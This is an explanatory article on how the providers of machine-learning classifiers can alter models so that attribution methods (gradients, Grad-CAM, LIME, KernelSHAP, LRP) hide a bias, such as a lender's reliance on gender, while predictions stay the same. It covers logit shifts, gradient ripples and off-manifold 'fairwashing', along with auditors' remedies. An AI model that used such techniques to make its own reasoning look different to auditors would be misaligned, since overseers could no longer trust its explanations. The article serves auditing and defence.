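# Training or modifying models to produce deceptive feature attributions

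## What attributions measure and what it means to deceive them

Feature attribution explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. Given an input such as a loan application or a photograph, an attribution method, or explainer, gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. For images, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. Other kinds of explanation include counterfactuals and example cases, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes attribution as extremely popular.

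Developers use attributions to find faults in models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Regulators and customers use attributions to check whether a model relies on information it should not use, such as race or gender. These checks give some people a reason to cheat. Whoever controls a model can alter it so that its attributions look harmless while its predictions stay the same, or nearly the same.

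Work on this subject recurrently involves a provider, who controls the model, and an auditor, who examines it through attributions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a provider who wants to deploy a biased classifier for decisions on parole, bail or credit. The provider has to let customers and regulators query the classifier, and they are unlikely to approve it if they detect the bias.

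### A lender that decides by gender

Slack and colleagues built classifiers of this kind on real records. One of their data sets, German Credit, covers about 1,000 loan applicants, 69 percent of them men, each labeled a good or bad customer. Their biased classifier used only gender. A slightly softened version will serve as a running example. Let $g$ be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and let credit history, employment and the other features have no effect.

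A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the lender's model gives "good customer" the logit $2g-1$ and "bad customer" a constant logit of 0. A man then has logits 1 and 0, so his probability of being a good customer is 0.73. A woman has logits −1 and 0, so hers is 0.27. If the lender approves everyone above one half, every man gets a loan and no woman does. Adding the same number to both logits would not change these probabilities, which matters because many explainers work on the logit.

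An accurate attribution for this model should give gender all the credit. Below, $f$ is the quantity to explain (here the "good customer" logit), $x$ is the input with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$.

### Explainers that use derivatives or internal signals

The simplest explainer is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the logit changes at $x$ as feature $i$ changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used its absolute value to draw saliency maps for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For every applicant, the gradient of the lender's model is 2 for gender and 0 for all other features.

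Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input uses the same local slope but multiplies it by the feature's value, to try to measure what the feature contributes as it stands. A male applicant gets a gender score of 2, but a woman gets 0 because the data code women as 0, even though gender is the only reason she was refused.

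Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients uses the slopes at every point on the straight line from baseline to input. The scores add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, which is called completeness. But they can depend heavily on the baseline. The refused woman again gets 0 for gender with an all-zeros baseline, but −2 when the baseline is an otherwise identical man.

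Raw gradients of deep networks are noisy, and SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon$ added:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right|\,\right]$$

So it reads slopes in a small cloud around $x$, typically at around 50 points.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

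$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Each neuron receives a share of the relevance $R_k$ proportional to what it fed forward, and the total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. LRP is therefore computed directly from the activations and weights, but it sometimes differs less from gradient methods than this suggests. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a common variant of the rule reduces to gradient times input in networks without bias terms that use rectified linear units (units that output zero for any negative input).

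Grad-CAM is for convolutional image networks, whose later layers hold a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, $A^k$. It computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of grid positions, and then enlarges the map $M$ to the size of the image. It reads the activations of one late layer and the logit's gradients with respect to them, so what happens between the pixels and that layer enters only through the activations.

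### Explainers that use only outputs

An auditor who cannot see inside the model can still send it inputs and record the answers. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turns those answers into scores in four steps. It makes altered copies of $x$, queries the model on each, weights the copies by their closeness to $x$, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results:

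$$\min_{h}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-h(z)\big)^2+\Omega(h)$$

Here $z$ records which alterations were made to a copy, $x_z$ is the copy itself, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of the fitted $h$ are the attributions. LIME alters a photograph by greying out patches, a text by dropping words, and tabular data by adding random noise to the feature values. LIME therefore uses the model's output on artificial inputs near $x$, about 2,000 of them by default according to Noppel.

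KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. For any subset $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the values they have in $x$ and all others take values from a background sample of other people's records. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

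$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

with $N$ the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are already in place. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random ordering, so the Shapley value is the average contribution of $i$ over all orders of arrival.

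The scores obey an additive rule. They sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

With a background that matches German Credit, the lender's average logit is $2\times 0.69-1=0.38$. A woman's logit is −1, and gender accounts for the whole difference regardless of the order in which features are added. Her gender score is therefore −1.38, and all her other scores are 0. A man's gender score is 0.62.

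The exact sum needs a value of $v$ for each of $2^d$ subsets, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression, without the penalty and with the particular weights

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

has the Shapley values as its solution, where $|z|$ is the number of features kept from $x$. KernelSHAP runs that regression on a sample of subsets. What it reads from the model is its output on blends of $x$ with background records.

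Shapley values have been attractive for audits because they are the only scores that satisfy four conditions together: they add up to the full amount, treat interchangeable features alike, give nothing to a feature that never changes $v$, and combine linearly when two games are added. But these conditions don't constrain how $v$ is computed, and here it comes from blended inputs. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the model's average output over people who share the known features. KernelSHAP simplifies this by treating features as independent, which can produce impossible inputs, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

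Researchers assume that real data fill only a small, low-dimensional region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. Inputs or directions that leave it are off-manifold. To check how far LIME's altered copies of real records lie from the manifold, Slack and colleagues plotted them alongside the originals from COMPAS, a data set on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Even after everything was compressed to two dimensions, the copies had a visibly different distribution from the real records.

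Every explainer above therefore relies on something other than the model's predictions on real inputs, which may be a slope, an activation, or a prediction about a person who could not exist. The lender's customers never encounter any of these. A provider who can change them without changing the decisions can mislead. Scaffolding is the most direct way to do this. It uses a wrapper that answers real inputs with one classifier and an explainer's artificial queries with another.

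### Model manipulation and its neighbours

Model manipulation changes a model, not its inputs, so that its attributions mislead while preserving its predictions. The change may be further training, a new architecture or a wrapper. Noppel classifies wrappers separately, as manipulation of the whole system. But an auditor who only sends queries and receives answers interacts with the wrapper and the classifier inside it as one model.

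Much of the literature on unreliable explanations concerns problems other than models trained or modified to deceive. In an input attack, the model stays the same and the attacker, who can be any user, perturbs a picture, often invisibly, to change its saliency map. The provider can also tamper with the explainer. Noppel describes a scheme in which the provider trains a set of unbiased stand-in models and, for each customer, reports the explanation of whichever stand-in comes closest to the biased model's prediction. This works only if the provider supplies the explanations, so an auditor can avoid it by running her own explainer on the real model.

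Deception can also work by selecting which attribution to report, which requires no tampering. The refused woman's gender score was 2 under the gradient, −1.38 under KernelSHAP, and 0 under integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline. A lender could report only the 0, which is correctly computed. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly from the baseline (0, 0) and gives all of it to $x_2$ from the baseline (1, 0), and both answers are valid relative to their baselines. They also cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

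Selection is fairly simple to remedy, since the auditor can choose the explainer and its settings beforehand. Model manipulation is harder to address because this may not help. Slack and colleagues got misleading results from unmodified implementations of LIME and KernelSHAP because they had altered the classifiers being explained.

### Two conditions for deception

A manipulated model is deceptive when it keeps the original model's predictions on real data but its attributions misrepresent what those predictions depend on.

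The usual measure for the first condition is fidelity, the share of real inputs on which the manipulated model makes the same prediction as the original. Some experiments report only that the model stayed accurate. Noppel considers accuracy the more sensible target in most attack scenarios, which is probably right for a provider who only has to pass a performance test. But preserved accuracy is much weaker evidence of deception than high fidelity. In the German Credit dataset, 70 percent of applicants are good customers, so a model that approves everyone is right 70 percent of the time without using gender. If a lender's old model discriminated by gender and was equally accurate, replacing it with this one would preserve accuracy but end the discrimination. More generally, two binary classifiers that are each wrong on a quarter of cases can disagree on up to half of them.

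Claims of deception most easily go wrong on the second condition. Suppose that the lender retrains the model and gender's score falls from the highest of any feature to nearly zero. The change in the scores would look the same whether the new scores are false or the model has stopped using gender and the scores are accurate.

Some researchers add a term to the training objective that pulls attributions towards a target, such as the object in a photograph rather than its background, hoping the model will learn to rely on the right features. A manipulator can add much the same kind of term to mislead. Noppel points out this resemblance and asks whether models trained for the honest purpose really stop relying on spurious cues or whether the training inadvertently forges their explanations.

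The retrained model could also fall between repair and forgery by basing its decisions on another field that tracks gender closely, such as occupation. Changing gender alone would then alter nothing, so KernelSHAP's zero for gender would be accurate rather than deceptive. An auditor would still have good reason to care about the proxy, because the model would refuse nearly all the same women. Whether an attribution should credit gender in such a case is disputed. Sarpong and Commey report that some want scores to measure the effect of changing one feature alone, while others want scores to reflect correlations in the data, which can give gender credit through the features correlated with it.

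Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the model's reliance on gender that does not come from the explainer under suspicion. One test is to switch the gender on real applications, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the decisions change. But a switched application is itself an artificial input, so a model that treats artificial inputs differently may pass even if it uses gender to decide real applications. Experimenters can avoid this problem by starting from a rule they wrote themselves, as Slack and colleagues did. If the altered model still decides every real application as a gender-only rule would, and no other feature or combination of features reveals gender, then its decisions depend on gender, whatever score the explainer gives that feature.

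## Proofs that logit gradients can change while every probability stays the same

The lender in the running example could remove gender from its model's logit gradients without retraining anything or changing a single probability. It would use the fact, noted earlier, that adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this number can be any function $g(x)$ of the input, so it can differ from one applicant to the next. (From here on, $g$ is this function and no longer the gender variable.)

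### Adding the same function to every logit

Let a classifier have logits $f_1,\dots,f_C$ for its $C$ classes, and let an altered copy have logits $\tilde f_c(x)=f_c(x)+g(x)$. Then

$$\tilde p_c=\frac{e^{f_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{f_k+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{f_k}}=p_c$$

$$\nabla \tilde f_c=\nabla f_c+\nabla g$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels, so every probability stays the same at every input. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so it stays the same too. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, which the provider chooses.

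Suppose a model with two classes has logits $2x_1$ and 0, so that only $x_1$ affects its decisions. The provider adds $5x_2-2x_1$ to both.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | $2x_1$ | $5x_2$ |
| Second logit | $0$ | $5x_2-2x_1$ |
| First logit minus second | $2x_1$ | $2x_1$ |
| Gradient of first logit | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 5)$ |
| Probability of first class at (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

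An auditor who looks at the gradient of the first logit will conclude that only $x_2$ matters, when $x_2$ has no effect on any decision. The provider can turn the logit of class $c$ into almost any other smooth function $h$ by adding $h-f_c$ to every logit. However, the differences between logits never change, so choosing $h$ also determines all the other logits.

The same trick works on other explainers if they explain a single logit. The lender could replace its "good customer" logit with one that depends only on credit history, and adjust the "bad customer" logit so that every probability stays the same. KernelSHAP, run on the "good customer" logit, would then give the refused woman a gender score of 0 instead of −1.38, though her probability of being a good customer would still be 0.27.

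No experiment is needed to show that this meets both conditions for deception. Fidelity is exactly 100 percent, even on artificial inputs, so the altered model relies on gender just as much as the original did. The new gradient is correct for the first logit, which depends on $x_2$, but the auditor wants to know about the decisions, and no decision depends on one logit alone. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

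The disagreement is partly about what counts as the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a requirement called implementation invariance. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) describes it as identical attributions for any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. Logit gradients meet this requirement if the outputs are the logits, but not if they are the probabilities.

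### A demonstration on an image classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried the shift on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They took the network's last pooling layer, summed the activations at the top-left grid position over all channels, and added ten times the sum to every logit:

$$t = 10\sum_k A^k_{00}$$

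They then drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for a few photographs. The map for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball in the original network, but in the altered network the map computed from the logit highlighted the upper left corner. It also highlighted that corner for the class "maze" and for a photograph of a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities were the same for both networks.

The highlight's position in the corner is slightly odd, because Grad-CAM averages gradients over all grid positions before it weights the channels. By the standard formula, the shift should add to the map wherever total activation is high. A variant that weights each position by its own gradient would produce the corner highlight, but Lerma and Lucas don't discuss this. They also show only example images, so how badly the shift distorts maps in general is unknown.

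More training would not remove the shift, because the loss does not depend on $t$. The added connection therefore carries no error signal, and the original and altered networks would update their weights identically. Lerma and Lucas argue that the change would be hard to notice because the outputs are the same. This is true for an auditor who only tests predictions, but an auditor who can inspect the network's structure would see an extra connection from the pooling layer to the logits.

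A provider could avoid even this clue by making $g$ a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. It would then only need to add the same weights to those of every class in the final layer, which requires no new connections. An auditor who has the weights can undo this by subtracting the classes' average final-layer weights from each class's weights, which also leaves every probability unchanged.

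### Explaining probabilities or differences of logits

The simplest remedy is to explain the probability instead of the logit. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

A shift adds $\partial g/\partial x_i$ to the first term in the bracket. It adds the same amount to the second term because the probabilities sum to one. In the worked example, the gradient of the first class's probability at (1, 1) is (0.21, 0) before and after the change.

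However, probability gradients shrink as the model becomes confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. At $x_1=5$ the example model gives its predicted class a probability of 99.995 percent, and the score of $x_1$ falls from 0.21 to about 0.00009. The ranking of features within one explanation stays the same until rounding errors become large enough to change it, but scores for different inputs are no longer comparable.

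In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour probabilities over logits. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which they think may do better with logits. However, their own logit shift distorted Grad-CAM on logits. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability, which the shift cannot affect either, though its gradient also vanishes as the probability approaches one.

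An auditor can instead explain the difference between two logits, $f_a-f_b$. The function $g$ cancels, and the gradient does not shrink with confidence. An auditor who receives only probabilities can compute this difference as $\log(p_a/p_b)$. But the result explains why the model chose class $a$ over class $b$, so the auditor has to pick $b$, and features that support both classes equally drop out. This hardly matters for a lender with two classes, but for an image classifier with a thousand, different choices of $b$ can give quite different maps.

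One way to avoid the choice is to subtract a weighted average of all the other classes' logits, giving more weight to classes the model considers likelier. The gradient of this weighted difference is the gradient of the probability without the shrinking factor. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated earlier experiments with this method on nine ImageNet classifiers. They changed each image's pixels very slightly in the direction given by an attribution. Following the plain logit gradient raised the logit, while following the gradient of the weighted difference, or of the difference from the runner-up class, raised the probability and the accuracy. So logit gradients can point away from what matters for the decision even in networks that nobody has manipulated.

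A second test used photographs of birds for which the classifier gave substantial probability to two species. The less likely species had on average 28.8 percent of the top two's combined probability. Eriksson and colleagues blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring that species. The species' share rose to 46.1 percent with maps computed from the logit and to 75.9 percent with maps computed from the weighted difference.

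Auditors should also avoid logits when checking a saliency map. A popular check deletes the pixels with the lowest scores and measures how much the output changes. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that this check has the same flaw as the map if the output is a logit, and they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead. In the worked example, a logit-based check would confirm that $x_1$ is irrelevant, because deleting $x_1$ leaves the first logit at $5x_2$.

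Neither remedy works for every pair of equivalent networks. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, then added a constant pattern to every image and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The original and adjusted networks made identical predictions on corresponding images and had identical gradients. But gradient times input changed, because it multiplies the gradient by the altered pixel values. Integrated gradients also changed for some baselines. When the added pattern was checkered, the checks appeared in the heatmap. Switching to probabilities would not help, because these changes come from how the input is encoded.

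### Small ripples with steep slopes

If a provider can accept tiny changes in the predictions, it can also manipulate the gradients of probabilities and logit differences. Let $f$ be any such output, for simplicity with a single input $x$, and add a low, rapid wave:

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+\varepsilon\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad \tilde f'(x)=f'(x)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

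The output changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but the slope changes by up to $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the slope can change by up to 100, so a true slope of 2 can become anything from −98 to 102. A decision can change only if the output was within 0.01 of the threshold. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the outputs closer together and lets the slopes differ more, so however closely two models' outputs agree, there is no limit on how far their gradients can differ.

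In statistics, too, accurate estimates of a function's values do not guarantee accurate gradients. *DiffRatio* (2025), a paper on training image generators, notes this and adds a smoothness condition that does guarantee accurate gradients. A limit on curvature is one such condition. If two functions on the real line differ by at most 0.01 and the second derivative of their difference never exceeds 1, then by a standard inequality their slopes differ by at most about 0.14. This bound does not apply to the ripple because its second derivative reaches $1/\varepsilon^3$, which is a million here.

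Srinivas and Fleuret give a related example for the gradient of the loss, which the logit shift cannot change. They add $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, but the changes in its partial derivatives can total as much as $m\varepsilon D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=10{,}000$ the total could reach about 307,000. They did not build a network that behaves this way, and the argument shows only that such a network is not ruled out. They also point out that when a model is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a little noise from training can dominate the gradient even without the added sine term.

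Averaging over nearby points weakens the ripple, because an average slope depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{1}{2r}\int_{x-r}^{x+r}\tilde f'(u)\,du=\frac{\tilde f(x+r)-\tilde f(x-r)}{2r}$$

Each output on the right is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so the average slope is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/r$. With $r=0.1$, the largest possible error drops from 100 to 0.1. Integrated gradients benefits in the same way. KernelSHAP uses only outputs, so a ripple of height 0.01 can move an exact Shapley value by at most 0.02.

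SmoothGrad is less well protected because it averages a limited number of random points. With 50 points, a ripple with slopes up to 100 would typically leave an error of about 10, five times the true slope in the example. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) defines the method as an average of signed gradients, so steep rises and falls cancel. The version given earlier averages absolute values, which don't cancel, so its score would stay near 64 with any number of points.

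Milder fluctuations occur in ordinary networks. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph a short distance in a random direction, too little for a person to see any difference. The classifier still recognised every image, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. They suggest that much of the visual noise in raw saliency maps comes from these meaningless local variations. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs does not remove the effect of a logit shift, however. In the worked example, the gradient of the first logit is (0, 5) everywhere, so its average is also (0, 5).

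### Why ordinary networks have orderly gradients

Since logit gradients can change freely while every probability stays the same, it is puzzling that saliency maps of ordinary networks look sensible at all. The maps are noisy, but their high scores often fall roughly on the object. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier's logits also act as a model of the data.

They read the logits as unnormalised log densities, with $Z$ as the constant that makes the total probability one:

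$$p(x, y=i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities, so every softmax classifier can be read this way. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit is

$$\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla \log p(x\mid y=i)$$

On this reading, the gradient shows which changes to the pixels would make the image more typical of class $i$. If the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images, the gradient should follow the structure of real objects.

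Training a classifier doesn't require any such resemblance. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) proves that, under suitable conditions, training makes the differences between logits converge to the logarithms of the ratios between class densities. Training doesn't determine the densities themselves, because adding $g$ to every logit multiplies all the implicit densities by $e^g$ without changing their ratios.

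Srinivas and Fleuret tested their hypothesis by making the implicit density better or worse. They trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score-matching, a training term that pulls the logit gradients towards the gradients of the data's log density. Another used a term with the opposite effect, and a third penalised large gradients. To check the densities, they started from random inputs, changed the pixels to raise one class's logit, and tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the results.

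| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels with the lowest scores by the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the one with the worsened density kept the least. Because the first two might simply cope better with damaged images, Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the ordinary network. The gradients from score-matching and from the penalty again did better than the others, including the ordinary network's own. The results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, followed the same pattern.

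These results support a link between the implicit density and the quality of the gradients, but they do not show that density is the cause. The gradient penalty does not explicitly train the network to model the data, yet it produced the most recognisable images. Smoother gradients could explain the improvements in both density and gradient quality. The link is also uneven. When Srinivas and Fleuret varied the strength of score-matching and of a term that stabilises it, one setting gave 75.37 percent accuracy and 85.64 percent recognised images, while another gave 71.37 percent accuracy and only 40.72 percent recognised images, well below the ordinary network. The ordinary network's density also had an obvious flaw, since it rated noisy images as more probable than real ones.

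*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), a later paper by the same first author, moved the explanation towards robustness. It compared the gradients of CIFAR-10 classifiers with density gradients from a separate image generator. The resemblance grew with stronger training for robustness to small input changes, peaked at an intermediate level, and then declined. Classifiers with little or no such training had gradients quite unlike the generator's and were more sensitive to changes off the data manifold than along it.

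The density reading makes a clean saliency map weaker evidence for an auditor than it looks. The map may be orderly because it reflects what typical images of a class look like, and a provider can alter that part of the logits without changing any decision. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret models. If there is no alternative, they recommend networks trained with score-matching or a gradient penalty. This advice is more useful to developers studying their own models than to auditors, who have to take the model the provider gives them.

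## Proof and test that real data leave most gradient directions undetermined

Explaining probabilities or differences between logits protects against a logit shift, but a provider can still change how the model behaves off the data manifold. This can alter the gradients at real inputs without changing the model's decision on any of them. Most small changes to a real photograph produce an image that no camera would, and the gradient also depends on how the output responds to those changes.

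Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turned this idea into a theorem and tested it on image classifiers. (Fairwashing means making an unfair model look fair.) They were inspired by Heo, Joo and Moon, who had fine-tuned networks to show false saliency maps, and wanted to explain why that was possible.

### The theorem and its proof

Let an input have $D$ features and the data manifold have dimension $d$. Anders and colleagues assume that the manifold is smooth and that $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Small changes to a real input then lead to other real inputs in only $d$ independent directions, called tangent directions. For a handwritten digit, these might include changes in slant and stroke width. The other $D-d$ directions are off-manifold.

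*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated $d$ for common image collections from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The ranges below come from varying the number of neighbours from 3 to 20.

| Data set | Inputs $D$ | Estimated $d$ | $d/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 0.9–1.7% |
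| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 0.4–0.8% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 0.02–0.03% |

The proof is easiest to see with two inputs. Suppose that $x_2=0$ in all real data, and let $f(x_1,x_2)$ be the output of the original model. The provider builds

$$\tilde f(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,0)+v(x_1)\,x_2$$

On real data the last term is zero, so the outputs and the slope along $x_1$ are the same. But the slope along $x_2$ is now $v(x_1)$, which the provider can choose separately for each real input.

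Real data rarely lie on a straight line or a flat plane, so Anders and colleagues bend the coordinates around each real input so that the manifold becomes flat and the last $D-d$ coordinates are zero on it. They then add one term like $v(x_1)\,x_2$ for each of those coordinates. They blend the resulting local functions using smooth weights that sum to one everywhere. Every local function equals $f$ on real data, so the blend does too, and the slopes of the weights cancel there because their sum is constant. The blend is smooth on the whole input space and has whatever off-manifold slopes the provider picked. Anders and colleagues suspect that this extension theorem is obvious to differential geometers, though they could not find it in the literature.

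Their theorem about attributions follows from it. For any classifier $f$ with bounded slopes and any target map $h$, there is another classifier $\tilde f$ that agrees with $f$ on the whole data manifold and satisfies, at every real input,

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial\tilde f(x)}{\partial x_i}-h_i(x)\right)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

The provider keeps the $d$ tangent components of the gradient, because the predictions on real data determine them, and copies the other $D-d$ from the target. Only the first $d$ terms of the sum can then be nonzero. Anders and colleagues scale all scores to between −0.5 and 0.5, so no term exceeds 1. They prove the same bound for gradient times input and for a variant of LRP.

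The bound is a weaker guarantee for heatmaps than it seems, because Anders and colleagues scale the scores in coordinates that run along and across the manifold, whereas a heatmap shows scores for pixels. Suppose that real images of 28 by 28 pixels differed only in overall brightness, so that $d=1$ and $d/D$ is 0.0013. If the original gradient is 0.5 at every pixel and the target is zero everywhere, the whole gradient points along the one tangent direction. The provider therefore can't bring the map any closer to the target, and the mean squared error stays at 0.25. In manifold coordinates this gradient has a length of 14, and scaling it down to 0.5 would satisfy the bound only by making every pixel score tiny.

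Write $P$ for the projection onto the tangent directions. If the provider copies all the off-manifold components from the target, the remaining error is exactly

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\big\|P\big(\nabla f(x)-h(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

When the difference between the gradient and the target has no special relation to the manifold, about $d/D$ of its squared length lies along the tangent directions. So for heatmaps it is safer to read $d/D$ as the typical share of the squared difference that a provider cannot remove. That share is still very small for the image collections above.

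### A credit model that drowns out gender

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that uses logistic regression, which computes a logit as a weighted sum of the features. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the model discriminates heavily against women.

To hide this, the bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Every real applicant therefore satisfies

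$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}=0$$

The bank can add any multiple of the left side to the logit without changing the result for any real applicant. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times the left side, which changes the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The table shows the effect for applicants with an income of 0.5, who pay 0.2 in taxes.

| | Original model | Altered model |
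|---|---|---|
| Woman's logit | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Man's logit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradient (gender, income, taxes) | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 400.1, −1000 |
| Gender's share of the gradient's absolute values | 90% | 0.06% |
| Woman's gradient times input | −0.9, 0.05, 0 | −0.9, 200.05, −200 |

Both models give the woman a 0.30 probability of getting a loan and the man 0.72, but explanations of the altered model suggest that it bases its decisions on the two financial features.

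Gender's score is unchanged, but the bank has made it look negligible beside two enormous scores that almost cancel. Under gradient times input, income contributes 200.05 and taxes −200, and their sum of 0.05 is what income contributed in the original model. The sum has to stay the same because in a weighted sum with no constant term the gradient-times-input scores add up to the logit, which is the same for both models. An auditor who knows that taxes depend on income can add the two scores and recover the original explanation. She can also switch the gender on an application and see the logit change by 1.8 in both models, because the switched record still satisfies the tax rule.

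KernelSHAP would have the same problem as the gradient, because it combines one person's income with another person's taxes. If the background has as many men as women, a female applicant whose income is 0.2 above the background average gets scores of 80.02 for income, −80 for taxes and −0.9 for gender in the altered model.

The trick also depends on the tax rule holding almost exactly. An error of 0.001 in a tax entry changes the altered model's logit by 1, more than half the gap between men and women. Deductions and rounding would therefore change real decisions, unless the bank used smaller weights or a more complicated rule that still fitted every record. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They first tried two real credit data sets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants.

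### Networks trained to show the number 42

The theorem shows that a suitable function exists. It does not show that a network of a given size can represent this function or that training would find it. Anders and colleagues therefore took trained image classifiers and fine-tuned a copy of each to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\big\|f(x)-\tilde f(x)\big\|^2+\gamma\sum_{x}\big\|\phi_{\tilde f}(x)-h\big\|^2$$

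where $\phi_{\tilde f}(x)$ is the copy's attribution map for the image $x$. The first term keeps the outputs close to those of the original network. The second is an explanation loss that pulls every map towards the target $h$, with a weight $\gamma$ of 4. Since the first term compares logits, it also penalises adding the same function to all of them, so the network has to change its gradients in some other way.

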